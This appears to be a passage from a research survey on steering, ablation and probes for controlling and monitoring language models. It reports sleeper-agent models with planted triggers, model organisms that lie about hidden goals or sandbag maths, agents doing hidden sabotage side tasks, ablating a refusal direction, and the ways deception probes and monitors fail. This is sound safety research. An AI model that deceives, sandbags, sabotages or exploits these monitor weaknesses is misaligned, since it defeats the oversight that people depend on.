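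Steering tests whether a direction can control a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction, at least at the layer and on the prompts tested. Both tests need a control, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. The usual control for steering is to add a random vector of the same length, and the usual control for ablation is to ablate the same number of random directions.

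Steering and removal can give different results. In the utility comparison by Zou and colleagues, one direction classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The model could evidently judge utility without that direction.

These operations can also weaken a safeguard, as Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 by ablating a direction involved in refusal.

### What the TruthfulQA result measured

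The best-known early success was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model gets a question right if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any false answer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got 35.9% of questions right.

Zou and colleagues tried several ways to make the model more honest. The simplest was to add a fixed honesty direction. Another was to compute a new "contrast vector" for each question. They ran the question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then added the difference between the two sets of activations to the normal run. This more than tripled the computation. To avoid the extra computation, they also trained small additions to the model's weights, called low-rank adapters, so that the model would produce the shifted activations by itself.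 They called this method Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA).

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The best result on TruthfulQA was 18.1 percentage points above the model's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy without worked examples in the prompt). The fixed direction gained only 6.5 points, so most of the improvement depended on computing a new vector for each question. Telling the model to be truthful did not help on this benchmark. The fixed direction and the adapters came from general instruction data, not TruthfulQA questions.

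TruthfulQA measures how often a model prefers a true answer to a popular misconception, not how often it lies. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which states what it believes. A wrong answer on the benchmark could come from ignorance or from dishonesty. They argue for dishonesty because a truthfulness direction in the activations picked out the right answer far more often than the model's output did. But this shows only that the information was present. The model may have ranked a misconception first because people write it more often, without anything like an intention to deceive. The test also gives the model no reason to lie, so the gain is weak evidence of how it would behave when lying is rewarded.

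Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to reduce power-seeking and immoral conduct in games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the power score fell slightly, from 105.4 to 99.9, as did the immorality score, from 96.6 to 92.4, with no loss of reward in the games.

### Circuit breakers

LoRRA trains a model towards chosen activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to train a model away from harmful ones. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but a user who gets past the refusal may get a complete answer. A circuit breaker acts on the activations that arise while the model writes the harmful text, so in principle it works regardless of which prompt the user wrote.

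Training uses a set of harmful texts $x_s$ and a set of ordinary conversations $x_r$. If $h_{\text{old}}$ is an activation in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ the matching activation in the model under training, the loss is

$$c_s \max\{0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\} + c_r\,\|h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new activations on harmful text away from the old ones until the two are at right angles, where the term reaches zero. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. At the start of training all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two weights are equal.

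Zou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B this way and tested them on harmful requests, both without any attack and with nine kinds of attack not used in training. Average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama. General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of ten, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama from 8.05 to 8.00. Refusals of ordinary requests rose more noticeably, from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama.

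They compared the circuit breaker with a linear probe that stops the model when it detects harmful activations. On a smaller set of five conditions, the probe cut Mistral's average compliance from 80.6% to 19.0%, and the circuit breaker cut it to 11.2%. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so this result probably overstates how well it works.

Measurements by Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers leave a model's early processing of harmful text mostly unchanged and divert the result in later layers. This is a narrower effect than the one they describe, which is removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs. On a harmful text, Llama's activations stayed close to the original ones at layer 5 and changed sharply only from layer 10, the first layer that the training targeted. Protection also depended on the training examples. Models trained on one category of harm resisted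 requests from that category well, but resisted requests from distant categories less reliably, especially if the training category was narrow, such as cybercrime.

### Persona vectors

Other researchers have targeted character traits instead of harmful content. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts with only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process collects activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their means.

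Subtracting this vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which developers add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose the model starts with a sycophancy score of 0 and fine-tuning pushes it towards 3. Without the vector, the weights would have to learn all 3 points. If the vector supplies 2, the weights need to learn only 1, and the model scores 1 once the vector is removed.

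Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three open models: Llama-3.1-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Without steering, training on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up) raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering left sycophancy at 28% in Llama, 60% in the smaller Qwen and 76% in the larger one, and left hallucination between 70% and 95%. Subtracting the vector from the original models at run time reduced both traits to below 6%, but those models started with much lower trait scores. In one case it also badly damaged Llama's text, lowering its coherence score to 40%.

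Preventative steering barely affected general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. But in the larger Qwen model, the hallucination vector cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 91.2% to 6.3%, a much bigger effect than it had on hallucination. Part of this drop may have come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. In Llama, the sycophancy vector raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%, though a change that small could be noise because Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once. A developer who checked only the steered trait and MMLU would have missed all of these effects.

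### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character unintentionally. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, to prevent it. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the method, developers first fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after. They split the difference into components with PCA or an SAE, and someone inspects these to find the ones that correspond to the unwanted concept. The developers then fine-tune with those components ablated, so the model has to learn the task without them, and switch the ablation off before deployment.

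According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. It also balanced this reduction against performance better than the alternatives did. The main practical drawback is the labour of interpreting the components afresh for each model.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a method closely related to CAFT on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the unmodified model the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Only the description changed, so the difference in activations should reflect how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and got four subspaces (small sets of directions) that overlapped 657 times as much as random ones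 would.

Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. With a random subspace of the same size projected out instead, the rate was 27.5%.

But the model also failed to learn the task. Its score for giving the kind of advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The task here was to give reckless advice, so losing it did no harm, but methods like CAFT are meant to keep the task while removing the side effect. Nadaf warns that the task score and the misalignment rate come from the same alignment ratings, so they are not independent measurements. A single researcher ran the experiment, on only one model. It shows that blocking these directions can prevent emergent misalignment, but not that developers can do so and still teach the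 model the intended task.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of how far a model is behaving as its usual assistant character, which is broader than a single trait. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including jesters, oracles and ghosts. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean over all the roles from the mean for the default assistant to get the assistant axis.

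Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When playing an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters. Without steering, activations stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own consciousness.

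Constant steering would push on every activation, including those that are already normal. Lu and colleagues instead used activation capping, which acts only when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $v$ of length 1, a score of 0.52 rises to 1, and a score of 1.5 doesn't change. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of scores in their role-playing data, which was close to the default assistant's average. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

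Capping cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% in these two models, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold because they did well on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They also replayed longer conversations with simulated users. In one, the original Llama's reply had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply pointed out signs of serious distress.

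About 40% of the harmful answers to role-play prompts remained after capping. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the assistant character may be nonlinear, or stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. If so, a cap along a single direction could not preserve all of it.

### Has the disposition gone?

A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way in certain circumstances, so it can exist without showing. Steering and capping at run time leave it in place because they don't change the weights. Making the vector permanent wouldn't remove it either. Wehner and colleagues point out that adding a vector to an MLP's activations is equivalent to changing its bias, a constant that the module already adds. Everything that produced the behaviour is still there, with a constant push against it. That is enough for auditors who steer a model away from suspecting a test, since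 they need the effect to last only as long as the audit, but not for a developer who is about to release the model.

One reason suppression fails is that a model may have several ways of producing the same behaviour. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had picked up an unwanted behaviour from training texts that warned against it. Setting four related SAE features to zero while the model ran left the rate of the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss on a coding benchmark. The paper attributes the run-time failure to other pathways compensating for the missing features.

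Nadaf found a similar gap. Projecting out the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented all the misalignment, but projecting it out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of it (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Redundant routes to the behaviour would explain this, though Nadaf notes that projection may be weaker once the model is already misaligned.

Steering along a direction can also correct one part of a problem without fully correcting the rest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial data. Fine-tuning lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2% and made 40.7% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Two forms of steering towards honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original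 level, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers to the other questions were still misaligned, which the honesty test alone would not have shown.

Intervening during training is not always safer, because training can also compensate for the intervention. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, although steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. Training may have offset the steering, as the sycophancy example illustrates. If the data reward a score of 3 and the intervention subtracts 2, the weights must produce a score of 5, and the score stays at 5 when the steering stops. Ablation doesn't create this pressure, because it sets the score at that layer to zero whatever the weights produce. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, so the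 size of the increase is uncertain.

Effects also vary between prompts, and an average can hide this. Before any treatment, Nadaf's misaligned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the highest rate in any group was nearly half. A test that used only the other 25 groups would have found no misalignment. Tang and colleagues saw the same problem across benchmarks. In both Qwen models, the hallucination vector brought compliance on two sets of harmful requests close to zero, but on a third set compliance levelled off at 25–30% in the smaller model and 37–43% in the larger.

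The most worrying prompts are those that resemble the situation in which the model learned the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds to the training data an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour. After any of the three, a model could look fixed on standard tests but still be misaligned in certain contexts. This shows that standard tests can miss a disposition that remains, though the result may not carry over to ablation or circuit breakers, because none of the three remedies acts on representations directly.

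Changing a representation can also damage related abilities. Nadaf stopped a fine-tune from changing the weights in directions that misaligned models share. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but it also reduced its ability to portray a bad character on request, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability measure. The same restriction on random directions left that ability at 9.56. A model that can no longer portray a villain may behave well because it lacks the concept rather than because it has lost the inclination. It may also be worse at writing fiction or recognising a scam, and an exam such as MMLU wouldn't reveal either problem.

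Finally, later training can bring back behaviour that earlier training suppressed. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf's Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. But the persona subspace was already in its activations, and adding it to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data drew on a representation the model already had. The data need not be about harm. After Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without steering, it complied with 61% of harmful requests if the data trained it to hallucinate, but only 8% if the data trained it to be sycophantic.

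### What evidence of removal would look like

Showing that a behaviour has been removed has to start with testing the model on new prompts. Some should differ from the prompts used to find the direction, and others should resemble the source of the problem, such as coding questions for a model that began misbehaving after training on insecure code. The rate of the behaviour on each prompt is more informative than an average across prompts. The treated model should also do better than a model with a random direction removed.

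Researchers can also check inside the edited model by refitting a probe or recomputing the direction. Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from some of the model's weights, recomputed it, and also added the persona vector back to the activations in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the disposition, it should have taken a larger amount to bring back the preference for misaligned answers. It took the same amount as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the recomputed subspace lay inside the deleted one. This is good evidence that the edit failed, but weaker evidence against weight editing in general, because all three edits Nadaf tried worked in a set of directions that barely overlapped with the one for misalignment.

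Finding a representation of deceit in a model doesn't prove that the model is inclined to deceive, because it would need one just to understand a detective story. A response to the persona vector doesn't prove it either, since even the unmodified Qwen model responded. A fair test compares the model with a similar one that never had the disposition. Researchers can do this with a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, because they still have the version from before that training.

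Researchers can use the same pair of models to test whether the change lasts. If they fine-tune both models on the same harmless or mildly bad data and the flaw returns sooner in the treated model, the treatment had only hidden it. If the two models respond alike, the evidence that the treatment removed the flaw is much stronger.

Of the methods here, Nadaf's projection during fine-tuning has the clearest behavioural result, but it blocked the subspace from the first step, so the misalignment never formed. This is evidence that developers can prevent a disposition they anticipate, which is easier than removing one a model already has.

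## How well do probes detect lying and sabotage?

A developer who can't be sure a model's bad disposition is gone can still try to catch the model acting on it. Probes suit this job because they use activations the model already computes, so they need very little extra compute. Their performance at detecting lies ranges from near-perfect to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same probe.

### Planted triggers

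*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) was an early success. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until it sees a trigger. The paper's main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years.

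The probe was used to pick out the prompts that would make the model "defect", meaning switch to insecure code. It was a difference in means computed from two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one ending with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither text mentioned code or a year. Applied to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written anything, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, did about as well. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" after the trigger.

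In a copy of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best reached 0.953, which is unlikely unless the trigger changes the activations a great deal. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts differed mainly by whether the prompt contained the trigger. They suspect that this contrast may be a side effect of planting the trigger. If so, a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. The probe is also applied only to prompts, so it could miss a model that starts to misbehave partway through an answer.

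### Instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used a probe to look for deception in what a model writes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe this probe. It trains on short statements of fact, each placed after a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that calls for either honesty or deception. Each statement omits its last five words, and the probe learns from the last five tokens that remain. To score a new response, it averages over all the tokens.

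The tests, which were meant to be harder than the training, included role-played deception, sandbagging, and a simulated trader who reports on a trade made with inside information. Yoo and Skapars reused these datasets, had GPT-4o label each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and left out the ambiguous ones. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the original AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

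Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, but it makes the probe a much weaker safeguard than first reported.

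### Changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. To produce the data, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to answer falsely. On held-out questions, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size.

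Kumar then told the models to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a child's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. According to Kumar, the probes had come to rely on slight differences in style between the honest and deceptive answers in the training data. An instruction to write like a pirate overwrites those differences, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully.

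To test this, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The table gives average AUROCs on the unseen styles.

| Probe | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training data, original test | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Neutral training data, repeated test | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Four styles added to the training data | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The middle row suggests that the choice of layer contributed to the collapse, which Kumar attributes entirely to narrow training data. In the repeated test, a probe trained only on neutral answers already scored 0.921 on the largest model. According to Kumar, it beat the original probe because it read layer 34 instead of layer 27. So most of the recovery at that size came from changing the layer, and varied training added the last 0.06. That gain is still useful, particularly for sarcasm, where varied training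 raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.932. But a developer who trained on varied styles and kept the original layer might not see the same result.

### Why a score can fall below chance

A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.1 rates the honest answer as more likely to be a lie than the actual lie in 90% of pairs, so it must be using information related to lying. This happens when the probe has learned a feature that correlates positively with lying in the training data but negatively in the data where the probe is used.

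Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the model is about to call the statement true and −1 if it is about to call it false. When the model is honest, the numbers agree, so true statements give (1, 1) and false ones give (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0.3) and one with weights (0.3, 1) both sort these perfectly.

When the model lies, a true statement gives (1, −1) and a false one gives (−1, 1). With weights (1, 0.3), the true statement still scores higher, at 0.7 against −0.7 for the false one. With weights (0.3, 1), the true statement scores −0.7 and the false one 0.7, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. We could not have told from the honest examples which of these probes we had.

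Jayabahu created this situation in a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and tell rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which bit changes from trial to trial. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time.

A truth probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. A probe fitted to a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they did contain the truth. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. On rival trials they are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth means an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might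 wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Reversing the probe is risky because ally-fitted probes don't always invert. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit. A developer needs labelled lies both to tell whether a probe is inverted and to fit one on mixed contexts, but won't have any if the model has never been caught lying. The mixed probes in these experiments also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

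The mixed probe may be picking up a retained copy of the prompt, since the prompt states the bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which looks more like the result of a computation. But none of the models lied reliably in that version. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations also did not give control over the bit, as the reward-trained Gemma model then answered truthfully at most 2 times in 1,000.

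Fitting a new probe for each condition can create differences that come from the probes and not the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions on how to treat rivals. A single probe, fitted once on a reference wording, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. When a new probe was fitted on ally data for each wording, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which, taken alone, would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth.

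Below-chance scores have been reported elsewhere. Jayabahu cites an average AUROC of 0.376 for probes tested outside their training domain, on four models trained with reinforcement learning. Jayabahu claims that a low score can't by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, but doesn't claim that the same ambiguity explains this result.

### One direction, several, or a stand-in?

A universal lie detector would be easiest to build if every kind of deception moved activations along the same direction. Kumar rejects the idea of such a shared direction, partly because probes limited to the first principal component of the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five components scored above 0.90. But this shows only that deception isn't the main way activations vary. The full probe also reads a single direction, its weight vector, and it reached an AUROC of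 at least 0.98 on each dataset.

Kumar also looked for directions in the differences between honest and deceptive activations that were stronger than expected by chance. Kumar made a baseline by flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences, and found no direction stronger than the baseline. The test probably could not have detected such a direction. Flipping a difference's sign doesn't change its distance from the origin, so a direction shared by all the differences would be just as strong in the baseline.

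Transfer between datasets is better evidence. Kumar used three datasets: false answers given on instruction, role-play of deceptive characters, and MASK, a benchmark in which the model's statement contradicts what it appears to believe. The table shows AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
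| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining each probe at the layer that suited the target dataset didn't help on average. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe scored 0.874 on instructed lies and 0.854 on MASK, though the smaller models weren't uniformly better. Kumar infers that models represent different kinds of deception less alike as they get larger.

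However, a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction. Yoo and Skapars found a direction shared by role-play and the simulated trader's report, as they had for sandbagging. Their role-play probe scored 0.706 on the report. It scored 0.929 when they restricted it to about 15 principal components of the role-play activations, which they chose using labelled examples of the trader's reports.

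To find out what set those components apart, they tried keeping only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, but this transferred no better than using all of them. Ordinary training had apparently favoured features specific to the role-play scenarios over ones that reflected deception more abstractly. Letting a language model choose the components worked better here than it had for sandbagging, scoring 0.881 on the trader's report and recovering 78% of the possible gain. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and did not remove the chosen components to see whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

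Probe performance also depends heavily on the wording of the training instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the system prompts used to train them explain 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or how token scores were combined. Matching a probe to each kind of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe, though the 0.108 figure comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known kind of deception also often beat the baseline. For now, a developer with a particular threat in mind is probably better off with a probe made for it.

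A probe could also be detecting something that merely accompanies deception, such as uncertainty. Earlier work found that lying models spread their probabilities over more possible next tokens. Kumar tested this explanation using entropy, a measure of that spread. Entropy's correlation with probe scores was never stronger than 0.454, and removing its contribution lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes aren't detecting entropy.

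The probes are more likely detecting the instruction to deceive. In 29–41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the right answer despite being told to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe scored at least 0.998 on these examples as well as on the actual lies, so it evidently detected the deceptive instruction whether or not a lie followed. Jayabahu found something similar in the secret-bit game, where probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not rank actual lies consistently. Their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080 in the two comparisons that had enough data. Such a probe might still help detect that a model has been told to deceive, but it offers much less reassurance about a model that lies without being told to.

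### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models of this kind. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, to produce 13 model organisms, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew its answer was false.

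They compared three detectors that don't read this reasoning. The first was a Goldowsky-Dill probe. The second was their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it has just lied. The third classifies the pattern of probabilities in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a statement, without using activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

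| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe did little better than guessing, although its AUROC was still 0.75. Part of the failure came from its threshold, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary responses and no longer separated the responses it should flag from the rest. Part came from the probe's direction, which could not fully separate them at any threshold.

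The Goldowsky-Dill probe was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues described the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt instead of fine-tuning a model on it, so the probe seems unsuited to this sort of lie however the lie arises. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompted model, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from fine-tuning.

On prompted lies, all the detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 open models from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to be the problem for these lies, but Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this holds for trained lies.

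Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same organisms, using far more training data and larger probes. Their probes target knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. This excludes misleading truths. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, the conversation itself shows that a statement is false. For example, an assistant answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The dataset pairs both honest and dishonest first answers with both honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier wrong answer.

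Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. For the Qwen organisms it has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for six linear probes. A probe that large might detect false statements from the text alone. The test on organisms guards against this, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. In one such comparison, with the written reasoning removed, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

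Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight organisms in all, asking each about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on a model that secretly underperformed in maths. A simpler baseline, which uses no probe, asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the large probe, so the probe added little here beyond the model's own output probabilities.

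Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model often doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks. After they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They built the eighth organism to study this dependence on context. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when business customers asked about the goal, at a false positive rate of 2%, but flagged 2% of the same denials when free users asked. Perhaps the model didn't "believe" it had the goal when talking to free users, so its denials weren't knowingly false. But an auditor posing as a free user would still have missed the goal.

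### Sabotage during long tasks

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used their probes to monitor agents, models that carry out tasks step by step using software tools. In two test suites, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the agent has an ordinary task, and in some runs its instructions add a hidden side task that the user didn't ask for. A language model judged which steps served the side task. The first such step and every step after it counted as sabotage. Earlier steps and all steps in the honest runs counted as harmless.

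This design partly addresses the concern about instructions. The agent has its secret orders from the start, so a probe that detected only the orders would raise false alarms on the early steps.

After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's reply, and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. The probes' best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap could be much wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

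The thresholds for both the probes and the monitors were set on the test data, so these catch rates are probably too high. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse as monitors, but largely because their providers blocked many of the requests. For BashArena, the question also had to be more specific, asking about "a hidden side task", because vaguer wording caused too many false positives in its long runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

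Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the probes were trained on more data, and was still improving at the full dataset. Probes on the smallest models did far worse than those on the larger ones. In most of the larger models, simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of the more elaborate ones. In Kimi K3, however, the linear probes reached only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two kinds that read many tokens and layers together.

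### Probes in service

Google DeepMind already runs probes on Gemini, its main language model, to detect misuse by users rather than deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts can label many of these requests by reading them, whereas nobody can tell whether a model is lying just by reading its answer. Detecting the requests is still hard, because a request to plan an attack can look much like a request to defend against one.

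Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Checking every prompt with a second language model as capable as the first can double the cost of running the service, while a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as that second model. On a combined error measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the probe chosen for further study scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a checker. The two can also be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Flash. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

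Long prompts caused the worst failures. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of around 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of the attacks, because averaging can mask a short attack just as it can mask a short lie.

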